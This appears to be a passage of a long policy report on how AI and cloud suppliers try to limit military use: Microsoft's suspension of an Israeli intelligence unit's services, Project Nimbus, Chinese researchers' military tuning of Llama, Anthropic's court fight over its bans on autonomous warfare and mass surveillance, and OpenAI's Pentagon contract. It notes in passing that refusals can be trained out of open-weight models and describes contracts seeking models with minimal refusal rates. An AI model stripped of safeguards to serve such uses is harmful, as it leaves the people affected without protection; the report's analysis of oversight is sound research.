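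Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May. But by August, reporters had identified a unit, a country and a type of file, so the investigators knew what to look for. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

Some of the central allegations remain unresolved. Smith did not state outright in his message that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft has published no finding on whether the calls helped to plan airstrikes, and in its final summary of June 2026 it neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier statement about harm. After the August article, the Israeli military's spokesperson said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found.

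### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services that one unit used. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025) calls this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began.

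Microsoft kept most of its relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says it still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also still helps to defend Israel against cyberattacks. In a letter published with Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), human rights groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The groups are not parties to the contract, so they had no contractual power to require this.

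The Guardian's article helped Microsoft find the problem, but it also gave the unit fifty days' warning before the announcement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reproduces a later Guardian report that the unit appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Military officials quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* said the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing.

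A court case in the United States suggests that Israel lost access to evidence because of the cut-off. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) describes filings in the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, who is accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, gave the FBI copies of six recordings of his calls. It has since told the FBI that Israeli authorities have had no access to the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft blocked the services that held them. The defence wants the court to halt the authentication of the copies, and no ruling has been reported.

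If the filing is accurate, the backups were incomplete and a measure against mass surveillance also cut off evidence about one suspect. This is a predictable result of Microsoft's privacy rule, because a host that refuses to look inside an account can't separate forbidden files from legitimate ones and has to disable the whole service.

### The human oversight term

Microsoft's terms also require customers to use its AI services with human oversight. This requirement is much more relevant to an officer reviewing a list of nominated targets than the ban on mass surveillance is, but Microsoft has not announced any action based on it.

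A contract term requiring meaningful human control would be difficult to enforce with the kind of evidence Covington used. Thousands of terabytes stored in a signals-intelligence agency's account are at least a reason to ask questions, but a bill for AI services looks the same whether an officer spends an hour with the evidence or approves a name in 20 seconds. Microsoft would need the military's review logs to tell the difference, and its standard terms, as Microsoft describes them, do not mention any right to see those logs.

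### What Google and Amazon agreed to

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 with an initial term of seven years. It lets Israeli ministries, security services and military units move their data to Google's and Amazon's clouds. The Guardian obtained Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of +972 Magazine's account, describes the main terms.

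| | Microsoft's standard terms | Nimbus, according to the leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Mass surveillance of civilians, inflicting harm, AI without human oversight | Breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright, reselling the services |
| Data the customer may store | Any, within those limits | Any |
| Can the supplier suspend service for misuse? | Yes, as in September 2025 | No, even if the use breaches the supplier's own terms |
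| Cost of suspending anyway | None reported | A lawsuit and heavy financial penalties |

Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that activists would sue the companies in Europe, or that employees and shareholders would press them to leave. According to the reporting, Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept the terms.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes a confidential internal report, written before Google won the bid, which predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. A consultancy hired by Google advised the company to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. A second internal report, written after the bid, noted that the government's requirements would prevail if they conflicted with Google's terms, and that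 Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years.

The contract also limits what Google can learn from its own staff. It calls for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who receive information from the government that they may not share with the company. One of them could therefore discover a breach and be forbidden to report it to the people who enforce Google's policies. Microsoft may have had a similar problem. In June 2026 it promised to review how it manages security clearances in certain countries, but did not say why.

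Under another clause, if a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would have to pay Israel a small sum that encodes the dialling code of the court's country. An American order would mean 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one 3,900. The payment would give Israel early warning of a criminal investigation, which is one of the few ways an outsider could force the evidence into the open. Amazon said it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal duties "categorically wrong", and the Israeli Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless.

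### The companies' replies

Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It accused the reporters of falsely implying otherwise, but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent or "have visibility into their workloads". Israel's Finance Ministry would not disclose the terms, but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

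Google's statement and the leaked documents may be compatible. Israel may well have agreed to an amended acceptable use policy while Google gave up the right to suspend service when Israel breaks it. Shortly after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever end the service. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he replied. The tender requirements are better evidence of whether Google can cut off service than its general statement that a policy applies.

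Google and Amazon run the servers, so they could presumably still switch them off, but as part of the deal they gave up the right to do so without being sued. Even if five companies were each willing to ban mass surveillance, a customer could move to whichever one dropped its ban to win the contract. If Unit 8200 did move its intercepted calls to Amazon, as it reportedly planned, Microsoft's ban did little beyond ending Microsoft's own involvement.

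Israel has a reasonable argument for its position. A government that runs its ministries on a foreign company's servers has good reason to worry about a sudden cut-off, especially during a war, and Microsoft has no electoral mandate to decide what Israeli intelligence may store. A Lawfare analysis of Microsoft's decision describes "kill switches" in private hands as a new practical power to regulate state surveillance, one that brings new responsibilities.

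A contract could address concerns about suspension by requiring notice beforehand or letting an independent arbitrator rule on it. According to the leaked terms of Nimbus, the only limit on military use is Israeli law, which Israel can change. American "any lawful use" clauses have the same weakness. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 seeks similar protection against suppliers that switch off a system.

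### Journalists and employees as inspectors

Microsoft acted in September 2025, more than three years after its engineers had begun working with Unit 8200, which they were doing by early 2022. Its action required leaked documents, sources in two secretive organisations and reporting by three news outlets. The Associated Press had reported earlier that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200, but this led only to the review that found nothing.

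Employees had also been pressing Microsoft. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* mentions protests at the company's offices in the United States and Europe, organised by the workers' campaign No Azure for Apartheid. Datamation reports that Microsoft fired four employees. Outsiders cannot tell whether the protests or the evidence influenced the final decision more.

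Any Microsoft employee can now report suspected misuse of the company's technology, anonymously if they wish, through Trusted Technology Review, a new section of its internal integrity portal. As part of the outcome of the inquiry, Microsoft also promised better checks before it signs national-security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). The new channel should help an engineer who sees something odd and doesn't know whom to tell. It will help less if secrecy law binds the engineer, and Microsoft still decides what to do with a report.

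On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups filed a complaint asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate and take enforcement action. According to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups used a whistleblower's internal Microsoft records to argue that Dutch servers support an app through which Palestinians apply for Israeli permits. The complaint does not concern targeting, and the authority may reject it, but a regulator can act without Microsoft's agreement.

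Each of these routes depended on somebody deciding to leak, rather than on a system of inspection. Leaks are rarer and more dangerous when the work moves to classified networks, as Anthropic's work has in the United States.

### Models that anyone can download

A cloud host that learns of a breach can at least shut off a service. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lacks this option because users copy the files to their own machines and run the model without any connection to the developer.

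Meta has released its Llama models in this way, under a licence whose acceptable use policy forbids military uses, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. Their paper did not establish whether any unit had used it.

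Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

Under the licence, a user who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model and must then delete it. Disputes go to courts in California. These terms may deter a company with offices there, but a Chinese military academy can ignore them. Meta could not check whether anyone had deleted the files, and the researchers could download another copy elsewhere. Training the model to refuse requests would not have been much of an obstacle either, because people who have the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

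The breach became public only because the researchers published a paper about it. An army that wanted to keep such a tool secret would not have published one, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common military use is.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies, including those working on defence, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. It made a similar exception for close allies, among them Britain and Australia. Meta was entitled to change its policy, and the timing does not prove that the report caused the change. Meta lifted the ban for the American agencies and contractors most likely to have obeyed it, but kept it for everyone else, including the Chinese researchers who had ignored it.

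When an army runs a model with published weights, such as Llama, on rented servers, the company that owns the servers can still cut off the service if its contract with the army allows this. No company can do so if the army runs the model on its own servers.

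## Anthropic's use restrictions and the two court rulings

A developer can lose control of a model without publishing its weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, but once the US military runs a copy of Claude on a classified network, Anthropic cannot change or stop that copy, just as Meta cannot recall a downloaded Llama. This became clear in court in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use and the Department of Defense excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have ruled on the department's actions, with opposite results.

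### The two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other defence contractors build Claude into their own products.

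The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, monitoring software looks for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic also wrote a looser usage policy for the military. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". At first, the department did not treat these two bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

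Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed the model was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A better model might remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

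### From negotiation to designation

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth then extended this demand to all the department's AI contracts in his January memorandum. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

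On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national-security systems, and it allows the government to exclude them. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that using the Act would have meant the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

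Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two separate statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought they were "very close".

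### A question about an operation, and a telephone call

Michael's case against Anthropic rested partly on a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the appeal record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

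The record before Lin did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, objected to the operation on legal or moral grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it.

The appeals court described the episode in stronger terms. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a dispute over whether the contractual bans covered the operation left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum of 2 March, in which he wrote that the terms of the contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use. The question could still have worried the department, but by then the two sides agreed that the contract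 did not forbid the use.

Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the bans. In his memorandum, he described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy. In his public refusal, Amodei said the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

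If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic may have meant the exceptions as a concession. But a commander can plan around a fixed ban months ahead. If exceptions depend on a telephone call, the commander does not know in advance what the software will be allowed to do, and someone at a private company decides during the operation. The department had good reason to refuse that arrangement, whoever proposed it.

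### What Anthropic could see and stop

In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude "before or during a military operation". The evidence did not support this claim, and Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

She based this on a detailed account from Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or to a prime contractor. After that, the company cannot alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts that military users enter. The model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department would test before anyone used it in operations.

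A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that no longer claimed Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The government's lawyers then wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes.

This left Anthropic in a weaker position than Microsoft was in with Unit 8200, because Microsoft had its own business records and could cut off the service. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon that fired without anyone's approval, Anthropic would have found out only if someone in the department or at a contractor had told it.

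Apart from waiting for a leak, Anthropic's obvious way to check on its restrictions was to ask the contractor. When an executive asked, the department used the question as evidence against the company. According to Michael's memorandum, the question had "further compounded" Anthropic's hostile posture. This gives other suppliers reason to think that asking how the military uses their products could be held against them.

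Training gives Anthropic some influence over Claude before delivery. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using it. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem.

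The two courts described different protections, and both can be right. A model can refuse to help make a biological weapon because the request itself often reveals the purpose. Whether a use violates a ban on lethal autonomous warfare depends on what happens after the model produces its output. If Claude labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, it may have no way to tell whether the label goes to an analyst or straight to a drone. Training is therefore a much less dependable way to enforce this ban.

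### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the department's national-security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in Lin's court in California. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, applies to federal agencies generally. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review decisions under Section 4713.

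On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, rather than a company's openly stated position on a contract. She reasoned that many technology suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and explained in public why it would not sign.

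Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained only boilerplate statements to that effect. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the department used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

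Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional authority. Her ruling did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

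| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
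| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

The two statutes are worded differently, so the different results under them do not strictly contradict each other. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

The courts do disagree on the First Amendment. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning, which relies heavily on the order of events. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority concluded that the department had excluded Claude because of the refusal rather than the advocacy.

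Lin noted that the two bans had also been in place for two years without trouble, and that the government first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute had become public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the department's rights under the contract. If so, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had signed the new terms, so its refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

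The timing doesn't settle this disagreement, because in his statement of 26 February Amodei both refused the term for the final time and publicly criticized it. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and it supports Lin because it cites the publicity as well as the contract terms. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under section 4713. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from military contractors altogether, both of which look much more like punishment.

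### Can an open restriction be a supply-chain risk?

Section 4713's longer list covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. The case depended on whether "manipulate" implies a bad motive.

The majority held that motive does not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, quotes the definitions that the majority adopted. To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is controlling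 the product's design to decline some uses, even if its intentions are good.

Henderson read the same list and reached the opposite conclusion. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile conduct, and courts often interpret the last, general item in a list in light of the specific ones before it. She concluded that the law targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's honest enforcement of its stated terms. Frazier (2026) likewise objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

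The majority fairly points out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it wrote "an adversary" in the older statute, and presumably meant something by the change. But a change in who can create the risk is weak evidence of what that person must do. An insider at a friendly company can also sabotage a product, so "any person" makes sense even if the law covers only hostile acts.

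The literal definition also covers much ordinary software. If a company sells the department a translation program that locks out the 501st user until the department buys another licence, the company has controlled the product's design so as to decline to allow a use. A secretary would still have to find that excluding the program was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. These conditions are the main protection suppliers have left under the majority's reading, but the court defers heavily to the department on national security.

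It is less certain that a contract term alone would be enough. The majority's summary of its reasons begins with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, rather than with the usage policy. When Anthropic said it had no back door or "kill switch", the court replied that the company shapes each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A supplier that wrote the same two bans into its contract but had no influence over how its product behaved could try to argue that its case is different.

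Henderson thought the ruling went further than that. In a passage that CCIA quotes, she wrote that on the majority's view, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms on a model already in service. But Anthropic, like nearly every AI developer, could train its next model to refuse more. At least while the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the department has to assume that openly insisting on a limit may get it excluded.

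### The case against a supplier's veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict how a war is fought, but neither can dismiss a software company's executives. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said much the same in April, in a statement reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

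A base might rely on a Claude-based program to sort radar tracks during missile attacks. If the next version of the model is slow to classify some tracks, or if lawyers argue about whether the program counts as autonomous warfare, troops could die before anyone resolves the problem. Replacing the program would take time. The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, which suggests how disruptive a sudden loss would have been.

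Courts are also badly placed to second-guess such risks in wartime. In April, more than five weeks into the Iran campaign, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI technology during a war.

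These are good reasons for the department to avoid depending on Anthropic, but it could have done that by buying from someone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing. Amodei had also offered to help with the transition. The government's best reply is that other contractors' products also contained Claude. Checking every use by every prime contractor would have been slow, and the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break". Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem.

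A future version could also contain hidden changes that testing misses, because testers cannot try every prompt. But under the process Lin described, the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. It also conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That leaves the department's judgement that it could not trust this particular supplier.

The argument from elected authority also leaves open whether the two limits are wise. Congress is elected too, and it could impose both limits by statute. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the uses they forbid.

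### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint in the petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also relies on the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision.

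On 20 November the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the subject is important enough to attract the full court's attention.

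In April, the government appealed the temporary injunction that Lin issued in March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August decision. The day after that decision, Whitford (2026), in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*, described appeals only as possible.

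For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling stops the department from punishing those contractors for using Claude in unrelated business, and stops other agencies from relying on Trump's order to refuse Claude.

### What neither ban covered

Even if Anthropic had won every argument and the department had fully obeyed both bans, an officer could still have approved a list of targets Claude recommended without reading anything about them.

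The D.C. Circuit describes autonomous warfare in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", determines that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike. Judge Lin's March decision, reprinted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, refers to "fully autonomous lethal weapons". A decision aid can do everything in the D.C. Circuit's description except launch the strike. If a person gives the order, Anthropic's ban does not apply on any ordinary reading.

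| Use of Claude | Does either ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A drone chooses a vehicle and attacks it without anyone's approval | Yes, as lethal autonomous warfare |
| A program searches millions of Americans' records for suspects | Yes, as mass surveillance of Americans |
| A program searches millions of foreigners' records for people to attack | No, if a person approves each attack |
| Claude ranks 1,000 buildings and an officer spends an hour checking each | No |
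| Claude ranks 1,000 buildings and an officer spends 20 seconds on each | No |
| Claude summarises a suspect's file, omits the report that clears him, and an officer approves the strike | No |

American forces used Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline. If Admiral Cooper was right that humans made every final decision, those forces complied with the ban on autonomous warfare, no matter how briefly they looked at each target.

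This gap is more serious because Anthropic imposed its ban on the grounds that it thought Claude was too unreliable to be trusted with lethal decisions by itself. Requiring human approval does not make Claude more accurate, so it makes the system safer only to the extent that the reviewer catches Claude's mistakes. Neither ban specified the time, evidence or authority a reviewer needs to do that.

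The ban still had some value because it kept a person in a position to refuse, and even a bored or hurried officer may occasionally notice a playground in the picture. It also prevented the department from removing the reviewer altogether once the software seemed good enough. But most of the military uses of AI that officials have described so far have involved recommendations to people, so the ban covered the less common case.

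Anthropic could argue, much as Blanchard and Bruun do, that a system is autonomous in practice if people approve its recommendations automatically. To make that argument about a particular unit, Anthropic would need the military's review logs, but it could not even see the prompts.

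## The OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts for classified networks

Between February and May 2026, several of Anthropic's rivals agreed to let the Department of Defense use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI maintains that its agreement still protects the limits Anthropic wanted, and does so better than Anthropic's own contract did. It has published some of the wording, so outsiders can check part of that claim. Journalists have reported a few phrases from Google's agreement. Almost all the terms that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted are secret.

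### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Intercept later sued for records of the awards under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and that these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. By September 2026, the government had released a classified-network contract only for OpenAI.

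A model bought for one purpose can later be used for another. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) explains that Hegseth's January memorandum requires the CDAO to make models and data from the department's lead projects available to its other projects. A supplier that was comfortable with the original purpose may never learn that its model is being used for a different one.

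### OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for the use of the company's technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The list includes no exceptions.

The contract wording published on the same page is narrower. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars its use "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

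It is unclear whether any rule meets that condition. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows a weapon to choose its own targets once senior officials have approved the weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human *control*, so the sentence forbids nothing. OpenAI could answer that the parties must have meant something by the sentence, and that the directive was the obvious policy to have in mind. Even under that reading, a drone that had passed the senior review could use OpenAI's model.

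The term therefore adds little to what the department already had to do, but it lets OpenAI object when a unit ignores a directive in a way that also breaches the contract, provided OpenAI finds out. Without the term, only the unit's superiors could complain.

The next part of the sentence, which is more relevant to targeting aids, bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker". If a rule requires a person to approve a strike, the model may not approve it instead. It may still recommend targets to an officer who approves each one at a glance, because the published wording does not specify how much time or evidence an approval requires. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the agreement reflects a principle of "human responsibility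 for the use of force". That standard is also modest, because an officer can be responsible for a decision he or she barely examined.

A third sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It cites the directive, and presumably also does not cover programs that only recommend targets.

### If the department changes its policy

OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. This wording took on practical importance in June, when President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

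The published wording supports OpenAI on testing, because the testing sentence names the directive and gives its date, 25 January 2023. The sentence on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, which could easily mean the policy in force when someone uses the system. A government lawyer would add that the drafters knew how to fix a date and did so in only one of the two sentences. OpenAI may have a general clause elsewhere that freezes all the policies, but it has not published one.

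If a new directive dropped both the testing rules and the requirement of human judgment, OpenAI could probably still insist on testing to the 2023 standard. But it would have a much weaker case for insisting that a person control the weapon.

The two sides can also amend the contract whenever they both want to. They signed it on 27 February and had agreed on new surveillance terms by 2 March.

### The March additions

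Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained that the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. The reference to commercial data answered this objection. But because the terms prohibit only intentional use, they could still allow surveillance of Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at foreigners. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts permit such incidental surveillance.

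One addition affects targeting. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. Fortune (2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, named three of them: the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the outdated label on the school in Minab. The exclusion would prevent many of the analysts who build target records from using OpenAI's models, but not the command staff who turn those records into strikes.

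The two published clauses do not contain this exclusion. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman said that serving those agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, so the department would need only OpenAI's agreement.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document labelled P00003. The document listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver and defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

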